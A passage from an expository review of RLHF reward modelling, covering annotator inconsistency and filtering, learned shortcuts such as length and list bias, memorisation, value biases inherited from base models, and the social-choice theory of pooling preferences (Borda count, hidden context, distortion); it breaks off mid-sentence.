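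Raj's study suggests that familiar demographic categories capture little of how individuals differ, at least in how they use a rating scale. For each PRISM participant, Raj fitted a straight line,

rating = α · (reward model's score) + β

where β reflects how generous the person's ratings are and α how closely they follow the model's scores. Raj then checked whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained the differences between people's lines. After a correction for the number of tests, only one effect remained: gender explained 1.8% of the variation in β.

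This is limited evidence about preferences, because a generous rater adds the same amount to every response, which doesn't change which one they like best. A negative α would reverse the model's ranking, but only one participant in 1,394 had one, after a statistical adjustment that pulled each person's estimate towards the average. The lines therefore predict the same ranking of responses for practically everyone. Older and younger people could disagree about a whole class of responses, such as those with jokes, without much effect on either number.

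### How much of the disagreement is stable?

Some apparent differences between people may arise because individuals' judgements change from day to day. In the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people favoured the same response after three days in 68% of cases. Those who had called a response "much better" favoured it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%). Those who had called it "slightly better" did so in 17 of 29 (59%), not much above the 50% expected by chance. The study used only the strong preferences in its later tests.

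Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found unstable ratings on a larger scale in two existing datasets. One PRISM participant saw the same exchange three times, a "Hello" followed by an offer of help, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In *PluriHarms*, where people rated how harmful it would be to answer a prompt, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of the annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

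How often people change their ratings depends on which items count as repeats. In the main analysis of PRISM, 20% of the pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person received scores at least 15 points apart. In a robustness check that included far more pairs, the figure was about 55%. Ghafouri and colleagues do not think every such change is an error. A neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model can reasonably seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

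They then examined what would happen if developers removed the less consistent annotators, using the measure described earlier, which compares the variation in a person's ratings within one kind of harm with a random baseline. Removing these annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper's summary presents this gap as the shift that filtering causes, but if both halves gave equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

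The changed verdicts are partly a result of using small panels, where the choice of annotators can matter. In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, drawing all five from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts compared with drawing them from everyone. Drawing all five from the less consistent half flipped 11.

The measure may also pick out people who do have real preferences. Prompts about the same kind of harm can differ in how harmful they are. In one pair from *PluriHarms* about student records, the first prompt asks how grades are recorded and the second asks for personal details, including names. Annotators' ratings averaged 28 for the first and 51 for the second, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected the second to be higher. Somebody who distinguishes sharply between such prompts gives more varied ratings within that kind of harm, and so looks less consistent than somebody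 who rates every privacy question 70.

The more serious objection is that filtering changes who is represented. If some groups are inconsistent more often, perhaps because the instructions are in their second language or the examples are unfamiliar, removing inconsistent annotators removes a larger share of those groups. Ghafouri and colleagues tested for this and found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. But their main model covered only 97 annotators, and *PluriHarms* (2026) was limited to English and to people based in the United States, so it can't show whether the same holds between countries.

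Filtering out annotators can remove a point of view even when the demographic mixture stays the same. The less consistent annotators were also more permissive, so dropping them would produce a stricter reward model. This would introduce a bias if their permissiveness was a real opinion, and correct the model if it was not. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

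Many methods in use estimate a person's reliability from agreement with other people rather than from consistency over time, which carries a greater risk of removing minorities. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for instance, alternates between inferring the true preference in each comparison and estimating how reliable each annotator is. A minority might agree with the majority on half of all comparisons and firmly disagree on the rest. If this kind of method takes the majority's preference as the true one, it will score each minority annotator as right 50% of the time, the same as somebody who chose at random.

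*NUTMEG* (2025) shows in simulations that standard models of annotator quality treated systematic disagreement between groups as poor work. Its method estimates a separate answer for each group, and it recovered the minority's answers even with a quarter as much data from them. Its estimates of how often the groups disagreed were less accurate when disagreement was very rare or very common, and some items may have too few minority annotators for the method to distinguish real disagreement from careless answers.

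*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that spam filters that look for unusual answers tended to catch honest annotators with minority opinions. On subjective questions, spammers (people who don't do the task properly) were often less random than honest annotators, since some of them gave the same answer every time. With most of the methods tested, removing more annotators narrowed the range of opinion without getting better at removing spammers.

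Asking annotators the same question twice helps distinguish minority views from guesses, because someone who firmly holds a minority view will repeat an unpopular choice and a guesser often won't. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add about 5% to the cost of annotation. But repetition can't detect annotators who understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and both can answer consistently.

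Nor would a quick repeat detect a change that affects everyone for the whole time they are at work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that long hours or distressing material might alter what annotators prefer, for example by making them favour responses that offer immediate comfort. If s is an annotator's state while working, the reward model learns the average over the states that occurred during annotation:

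P(y preferred to y′ | x) = E over s of σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s))

If strain pushed many annotators' judgements in the same direction, collecting more comparisons would not cancel the effect, as it mostly would for random variation. This is a hypothesis with no new data to support it, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderators rather than people who compare responses. If it is right, a reward model could pass a test on held-out contractors, like InstructGPT's, and still mispredict the judgements of users who read responses at home, because the held-out contractors work under the same conditions as the others.

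## Shortcuts and inherited values in reward models

Even a well-chosen group of annotators leaves much of a reward model's behaviour undecided. Their comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, and many scoring rules fit those comparisons equally well. The training method and the language model it started from partly determine which rule the reward model learns.

### Different rules that fit the same comparisons

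Suppose that in every training comparison one answer is both correct and longer than the other, and annotators pick it 95% of the time. "Prefer the correct answer" and "prefer the longer answer" fit these choices equally well. If a reward model gives *a* points for being correct and *b* points for being longer, training only requires that a + b be about 3, the score gap that corresponds to 95%. When a user gets a short correct answer and a long wrong one, their scores differ by a − b, which the training data do not determine.

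| Points for being correct | Points for being longer | Gap in training pairs | Gap in the new pair | Predicted chance that people pick the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 5% |

All three models have the same loss and accuracy on the training data, and further comparisons of this kind would never separate them. Separating them requires pairs in which the shorter answer is correct. This ambiguity is more serious than the arbitrary constant that a reward model can add to all the scores for a prompt, because the constant never changes a ranking.

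The language model's representations influence which of these rules the reward model learns. The last layer of a reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weights start at zero, and the two answers differ by 1 on a feature for correctness and by 2 on a feature for length. Each training step then changes the weight for length twice as much as the weight for correctness, and the weight for length also multiplies a difference twice as large. Length therefore contributes four times as much as correctness to the gap, 2.4 points against 0.6. In the new pair the gap is 0.6 − 2.4 = −1.8, so the model predicts that 86% of people will pick the long wrong answer. Real training also changes the features, but it starts from those the language model already has.

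Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models trained on the same comparisons can differ. They trained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of text. They then made five reward models from each, again changing only the seed. At 3 billion parameters, the 25 reward models predicted people's choices between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different language models each picked the best of the same 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of these differences may have been near ties, but reward models from the other language models gave the winning summaries significantly lower scores than the model that had picked them.

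*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) had already reported that, in other language tasks, changing the seed altered how far a model relied on stereotypes. Ensembles reduce this problem. Eisenstein and colleagues found that they work better when their members come from separately trained language models, but that policies trained on them still overused formulaic answers.

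### What reward models memorise

A reward model can fit a comparison by learning something that also applies to other people's choices, or by memorising it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two with a measure called counterfactual memorisation. For each comparison, it is the average probability that reward models give to the person's actual choice when the comparison was in their training data, minus the average when it was not:

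memorisation = E[P(chosen preferred) | in training] − E[P(chosen preferred) | held out]

If the averages are 0.90 and 0.85, memorisation is 0.05, because the model could predict the choice from other people's comparisons. If they are 0.90 and 0.30, memorisation is 0.60, and the model would have got the choice wrong without training on it. Two low averages can give the same difference as two high ones, so the study also analysed each average separately.

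To estimate these averages, Verhoeven and colleagues used PRISM, which has 57,900 comparisons, and the English part of Community Alignment, which has 137,000. About 770 people in India and the United States made the Community Alignment comparisons, choosing between responses from a single language model. For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on random subsets, starting from a Llama language model with 1 billion parameters. Each comparison was in 20 subsets and absent from the other five. They kept each person's comparisons together, so the held-out average measures how well the models predict the choices of new people.

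The researchers then trained a small network to predict the results from features of the responses and facts about the annotators, and calculated how much each feature contributed. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment. These are associations, and the held-out averages are noisy because each includes only five models. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

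The reward models memorised comparisons in which people had a strong preference. On PRISM, the models were better at predicting a choice they had trained on when the margin between the participant's ratings of the two responses was wider. For held-out comparisons, the margin made little difference unless it was extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues think the models' capacity would be better used on close or controversial cases. Part of the pattern on PRISM may come from the training loss, which included the margin. But on Community Alignment, where the loss did not include it, the margin still mattered more for training comparisons than for held-out ones.

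On PRISM, the most important feature was which language model had written each response. The reward models were never given this information but could infer it from the writing. They gave higher scores to responses from the language models that people also tended to prefer, so the shortcut often worked. It failed when a person preferred a response from a generally less popular language model, and the reward models mostly got such cases right only by memorising them. The shortcut also helps little in RLHF, where every response to be scored comes from the same policy.

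The reward models also predicted new people's choices well when they chose the longer, more complex response or the one that complied with the request, but had to memorise choices of short responses and refusals. On PRISM, the most heavily memorised comparisons included some where the person chose a one-word answer. These models therefore serve users who prefer short answers less well, even if some annotators shared that preference.

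These models probably memorised more than a developer would normally allow. Verhoeven and colleagues trained them for three passes through the data, although accuracy was best after one pass, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment. After three passes it had fallen to 63% and 69%.

Reward models do not memorise all their training data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small public reward model whose training data included 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic, and found that it disagreed with the annotator on 26% of them. The researchers also had GPT-4 judge which response was more helpful or harmless. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 86% of the comparisons where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of those where it had disagreed with them both times. Many of the disputed choices were therefore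 probably ambiguous or mistaken, and shortcuts may not be the main reason for the disagreement.

### Annotators with less formal education

On Community Alignment, the models were much worse at predicting held-out choices by people with at most a secondary education. This seems to conflict with the survey-based tests in the previous section, where the opinions of less-educated Americans were among the closest to reward models' scores. But the result may reflect how these annotators joined the project more than their education.

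About 14% of the annotators had at most a secondary education, and roughly nine in ten of them were recruited in a second wave meant to bring in less-educated people. Hardly anyone else was recruited in that wave, so the data can't distinguish an effect of education from an effect of different recruitment, timing or working conditions. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or choice of topics, and concluded that the recruitment wave was the most significant difference. One could compare less-educated annotators with others within the first wave, but it included only about 15 less-educated annotators.

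The measure also does not distinguish unusual preferences from careless choices. A reward model can memorise random choices without being able to predict new ones, so an annotator who clicks at random also shows high memorisation.

Whatever the cause, most of the second wave was usually in the training data, because each run held out about a fifth of the annotators. Training on comparisons from some members of a group did not ensure that the models could predict other members' choices.

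### Length, lists and jargon

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for shortcuts by changing one feature of a response at a time. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as it could. Four reward models and three commercial chatbots then compared the two versions. For each feature, three people also judged each of 100 pairs.

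The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their choice differed from that of the majority of human judges in 39.4% of cases. They disagreed with people on only about 15% of the list pairs, as people also liked lists, but more than half the time for vague and jargon-heavy responses.

All four reward models had learned from the same public collection of comparisons, Skywork. In a sample of 2,500 of these, when only one response had a list, the annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can turn such mild preferences into near-rules. If lists were the only thing that affected people's choices, a 65.5% preference would correspond to a score gap of log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. This gap is modest, but it means the model always scores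 the list higher when two responses are otherwise equal. Best-of-n then always picks the list, although more than a third of choices in the data went the other way. Training a policy on the scores can strengthen the preference for lists further and cause overoptimisation.

Newer reward models can also be biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths questions, pairing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model from OpenAssistant picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, picked it less often when it was padded, so they sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a long correct one.

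All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the one without the hedge higher. This is unhelpful for users who want to know when a chatbot might be mistaken.

### What corrections have achieved

Early corrections focused on response length. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists several, including balancing the lengths of responses in the training data, subtracting a penalty for long responses, and splitting the reward into a quality part and a length part so that developers could discard the length part. Recent methods cover more features and try to avoid overcorrecting.

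One approach adds training examples that contradict the shortcut. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was rejected. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. These pairs supply evidence that the original comparisons lacked, but the researchers decided which responses to reject, so the model learns their judgement from these pairs.

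*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original comparisons but reduces the weight of some during training. A comparison counts for less if the score gap changes a lot when the chosen response loses its formatting, padding or stock phrases. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to expose a reliance on style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Guessing would get 50%, so the smaller model was no longer misled but still did no better than chance. Calculating the weights once before training made results worse (38.5%), because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts that the method detects.

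It is also possible to correct a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal representations of padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to get a direction p that represents length. For a response with representation h, they removed the part that lies along this direction:

h′ = h − α (p · h) p

With α = 1, the removal is complete. In a test with 64 candidate responses per prompt, removing the length direction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

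The right strength of removal varied between models. Removing directions for stated confidence raised the correlation between one model's preference for confident wording and the correctness of the answer from 0.18 to 0.39. In another model, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13 because the removal also took out useful information.

This treatment did not fix two other biases. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models favoured agreeing with the user 24% to 63% of the time. The researchers could not reduce this without side effects, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. The models' scores also depended on how closely a response resembled the style of particular language models. This correlation was weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

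Removing one shortcut can make a policy rely more on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty shortened responses from 204 tokens to 170, but it also raised the policy's average stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither of these side effects. A likely reason is that dropping caveats shortens a response, and the reward model already scored responses without caveats more highly.

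Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses may not show whether the correction works without side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model with the same correction can succeed with one starting policy and fail with another, even when all scores on the fixed set are identical. They recommend training a policy on the corrected model, or using it for best-of-n sampling, and then measuring the responses' quality, length, confidence and flattery. This test can only detect side effects that researchers think to measure. None of the 30 published studies that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed reported enough to show that a correction worked without side effects.

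### Values inherited from the starting model

Shortcuts such as length have at least some basis in the annotators' choices, but Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found differences between reward models that came from the underlying language models. They studied ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They had each one score a long list of possible answers to 54 variations of a question asking for the best or worst thing in the world in one word.

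The list came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". For the best thing in the world, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the differences reversed.

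Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was between 0.40 and 0.43, a moderate effect. If two groups of scores follow normal distributions with d = 0.4, a random score from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The two families were also similar in that both had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. The Llama-based models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

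These ten models also differed in size and in the data and methods their developers had used. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using identical comparisons and settings, and found the same difference between them. It was also present in the probabilities that the two language models gave to these words before any reward training, including in versions not yet trained to follow instructions.

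More preference data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma but did not reliably remove it. With 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the difference narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In tests with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, it took about 100,000 or more to largely overcome the difference.

Even 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap for a third language model, Qwen, which favoured communion more strongly than Gemma did. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team used a training method designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, which may have preserved its values as well.

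One-word answers to grand questions are unlike ordinary chatbot use. Christian and colleagues point to earlier work that found similar patterns in answers of several words, but nobody has shown how much the bias affects a paragraph of advice. Suppose a user asks whether to accept a better job far from their family, and the annotators' comparisons contain little about such choices. If the bias carries over, a Llama-based reward model might favour the response that stresses the career, and a Gemma-based one the response that stresses family. Either preference would come from the text the language model learned from rather than from the annotators.

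Hiring a more representative group of annotators would not change this unless they also compared responses that bear on the question. To find such gaps, a developer could train reward models from several different language models on the same comparisons and collect more human judgements where the reward models disagree. Agreement would be less informative, because language models are trained on much of the same text and can share a bias that no annotator expressed.

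## How the mix of annotators determines what is learned

Annotators seldom all agree, even when they have compared the responses that matter. A pooled reward model averages their choices into one score per response, so a developer can reverse the model's ranking by changing the proportions of different kinds of annotator, even if no annotator's preferences change.

### The average that a pooled model learns

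Take one prompt with two responses, y and y′, and let p be the share of comparisons in which annotators pick y. If Δ is the gap between the two rewards, r(x, y) − r(x, y′), the average Bradley–Terry loss is

loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log (1 − σ(Δ))

The slope of this loss is σ(Δ) − p, so training settles where σ(Δ) = p, which means Δ = log [p / (1 − p)]. If the annotators come from two groups, p is the average of the groups' own probabilities, weighted by the share of comparisons that each group made:

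p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

Suppose group 1 prefers y 90% of the time and group 2 prefers it 20% of the time.

| Group 1's share | Group 2's share | Average preference for y | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.76 | +1.15 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.55 | +0.20 |
| 43% | 57% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.34 | −0.66 |

The sign changes when group 1's share falls below about 43%. If a company's users are evenly divided between the groups but only one in five of its annotators comes from group 1, the reward model will favour y′ even though the average user favours y. Collecting more comparisons from those annotators will not change this.

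The model averages probabilities, which is not the same as averaging rewards. Group 1 alone would produce a gap of +2.20, and group 2 alone a gap of −1.39. The average of these gaps favours y when group 1's share is above 39%, but the pooled model still favours y′ until that share reaches 43%. The mismatch arises because the logistic function flattens as preferences become stronger. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes earlier work that traces this kind of discrepancy to a variance term, which reflects how widely preferences are spread.

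### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences an annotator's choice but does not reach the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, momentary errors of judgement, the date, and the instructions the annotator was following.

The researchers tested the effect of annotators' instructions on a public dataset from Anthropic. For half the comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half, the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then gave the models pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers.

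| Training comparisons | Scored the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model falls between the other two on both measures. It learned a compromise between two questions that no annotator had answered together. The experiment varied the instructions but not the people, so it shows that mixing annotations affects what a model learns, but not how much differences between real groups of annotators would affect it.

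Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. A wide distribution is a sign of hidden context. In one version, the response itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The model's scores reflected the conflict between the two sets of instructions, even though it had no record of which instructions applied to which comparison.

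A developer can use these distributions cautiously by scoring each response on the bottom 1% of its distribution. This cut the preference for harmful responses to 20.3% in one version and 13.4% in another, with about 66% accuracy on helpfulness in both. Without it, both versions preferred the harmful response more often than the ordinary combined model did. Scoring responses this way would also lower the scores of harmless responses that annotators disagree about, including some that a minority of users badly want.

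### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two responses, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks them by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to another response, averaged over the other responses. They assume unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score.

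Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the scores fit the comparisons as well as possible, a small change to any one score no longer reduces the loss. For each response y this requires

average over z of P(y preferred to z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

where z is a random rival. The left side is the Borda count of y. The right side increases whenever r(y) increases, so a response with a higher Borda count must also have a higher score.

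Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response beats each rival, and the best-fitting scores when A's score is set to zero.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | +0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

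A majority of people prefer response A to B, and a majority prefer A to C, but the reward model gives B the highest score. It predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. This happens because the model has to place all three responses on one scale, and the unanimous preference for B over C raises B's score above A's.

This isn't clearly a mistake, since 40% of annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those that some people strongly support and others strongly oppose. Critics say it rewards blandness. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which three people prefer blue to red and red to green, while two prefer red to green and green to blue. Red gets 7 pairwise wins, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first although three of the five people like blue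 best. The paper calls this result counterintuitive, but a committee choosing a colour for a shared office might well choose red because nobody ranks it last.

Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with A, B and C, the 60% who like A best could claim to prefer C to B. B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would rank first with 60%.

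### The choice of pairs

If annotators compare only A and B, A ranks first by 0.41. Adding comparisons with C puts B first, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies this dependence on the sampled comparisons as a key limitation of RLHF.

The language model that writes the responses determines how often each rival appears. If both responses in every pair are drawn at random from the same language model, A scores higher than B when C makes up less than a fifth of the draws, and B scores higher when C makes up more than a fifth. Two developers could hire the same annotators, use the same prompts and still get opposite rankings of A and B because their language models write C at different rates.

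Paraphrases can have the same effect. Suppose a prompt's candidates are three versions of A, three of B and one of C, all equally common. C makes up a seventh of them, so A leads. Adding two more paraphrases of C would raise its share to a third and put B ahead. Halpern and colleagues report a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates. It provably keeps scores stable when someone adds another paraphrase, but the developer still has to decide how to measure similarity.

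### When the majority's choice comes first

Some work finds that reward models follow majority preferences under assumptions that differ from those behind the Borda result. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if a single Bradley–Terry model describes the whole population's choices, fully optimised RLHF produces the response that beats every alternative by majority vote. If that assumption fails, RLHF may produce a different response. In the example above, B could overtake A because no single Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences over A, B and C.

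Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses. This reflects how developers collect data, since paying a second annotator to judge the same pair doubles the cost. Each comparison then has one outright winner, and the model ranks responses by their number of wins. A response that has beaten all the others therefore comes first, and if the recorded choices form a consistent ranking, the model reproduces it.

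The "majority" in this theorem is the choice of the one annotator who judged the pair. Suppose a different random annotator judges each pair in the example with A, B and C. B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, while A wins both of its own only 36% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three get the same score. If one annotator instead ranks all three responses, as InstructGPT's contractors did, A comes first 60% of the time. The theorem guarantees that the model follows the recorded choices, but those choices may not match the population's.

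It also treats each prompt separately. A real reward model applies what it learns from one prompt to others, so single judgements on thousands of similar prompts can be averaged much like thousands of judgements on one prompt. Xiao and colleagues regard the majority result as largely a by-product of saving money on annotation.

When several annotators judge each pair, they propose taking a majority vote before training. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in majority votes. If A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, A comes first. If every annotator ranks every response, this method also respects unanimous preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers already reduce disagreement to majority votes. However, this discards the size of the majority, so 51% is treated the same as 100%. In the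 two-group example with equal shares, the model would learn that everyone prefers y, even though 45% of the choices went to y′.

### Limits of a shared scoring rule

All these results assume the model can score each response independently, but real reward models compute scores from features that many responses share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Such models can contradict a consistent majority ranking even when every pair receives the same number of comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that they can also contradict a unanimous preference, and that some richer models fail in the same way.

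Suppose a reward model's only feature is length. Everyone prefers a 100-word answer to a 200-word one, but prefers a 1,000-word answer to both. Two of the three comparisons favour the longer answer, and the differences in length are much greater in those two. The model therefore learns to reward length and scores the 200-word answer above the 100-word one, even though everyone prefers the shorter one. Modern reward models have thousands of features and adjust them during training, so they can fit such preferences far more easily, but they are not guaranteed to do so.

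Even with more detailed features, some pooled preferences fit no set of scores. Suppose three equal groups of annotators rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these proportions, A would have to score log 2, or 0.69, above B, B the same amount above C, and C the same amount above A. These three differences would add up to 2.08, but differences that start and end at the same score must add up to zero. The model's best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for each pair.

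Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, combine the two problems in one equation. They compare a reward model's loss with the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true pooled probabilities, and split the difference exactly into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss arises when different responses have the same internal representation in the model, and the agreement cost arises when no set of scores can reproduce the annotators' pooled preferences. A more detailed representation reduces the embedding loss, but it can raise the agreement cost by exposing preference cycles among responses that a coarser representation treated as the same.

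In the circular example, a representation that cannot distinguish A from C has to give them equal scores. B wins against one of them as often as it loses to the other, so it gets the same score too, and all of the excess loss counts as embedding loss. With a representation that distinguishes all three responses, the best scores are still equal and the excess loss is the same size. All of it is now agreement cost, because a single score per response cannot express the disagreement between people, even though the richer model can detect it.

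Dong and colleagues also measured both parts on people's preferences between jokes, types of sushi and chatbot responses. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, which they take as a reason not to make representations as rich as possible. However, a model with a richer representation can always match the scores of a coarser one by ignoring the extra detail. Extra detail would therefore never raise the total if the fitting were perfect, so the rise probably comes from imperfect fitting. Their results are stronger evidence that better representations leave real disagreement unresolved than that better representations do harm.

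### Lost intensity

A comparison records which response someone prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For a minority, knowing about the grant could determine whether they can afford college.

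Suppose mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for each of the 80% of students who are well off and raises it by 20 units for each of the other 20%. Average utility rises by 3.2 units. But if everyone reliably picks the response they prefer, 80% of comparisons favour the response that leaves out the grant, and the reward gap is −1.39. The gap would be the same if the benefit to poorer students were 2 units or 200.

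In effect, Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with the share of other responses that the person likes less. If one person's favourite response would change their life and another person's favourite is only slightly better than the alternatives, the two count equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this is not always bad, since a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

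Because people choose inconsistently, their choices preserve some of the lost information about how strong their preferences are. If each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, someone whose scores for two responses differ by 0.1 picks their favourite 52% of the time. With a difference of 5 they pick it 99.3% of the time, and with a difference of 10 almost always. Pooled choices therefore distinguish weak preferences from strong ones, but barely distinguish strong preferences from extreme ones.

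Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. If each annotator makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two responses produces the same data as one split evenly between two groups with strong, opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that two comparisons from each annotator can be enough to identify the types of people in a population and their proportions, if preferences have a suitable structure. The time annotators take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

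### How much utility can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much average utility people can lose because of this missing information. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that average utility could be half of the best achievable.

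Their model makes several assumptions:

- each person's utility for each response is between 0 and 1;
- each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, picking y over y′ with probability σ(s · (u(y) − u(y′)));
- the people who make comparisons are random draws from the population whose utility counts;
- there is a single prompt, and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

The constant s measures how reliably people pick the response they value more. If someone picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of comparisons, s is log 99, or about 4.6.

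Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback. This method predicts which of two responses people prefer, without using a scalar reward, then looks for a policy whose responses people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. With A, B and C, that policy would always choose A, the majority's choice. With the circular preferences, it would choose each response a third of the time.

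The bounds depend on one quantity:

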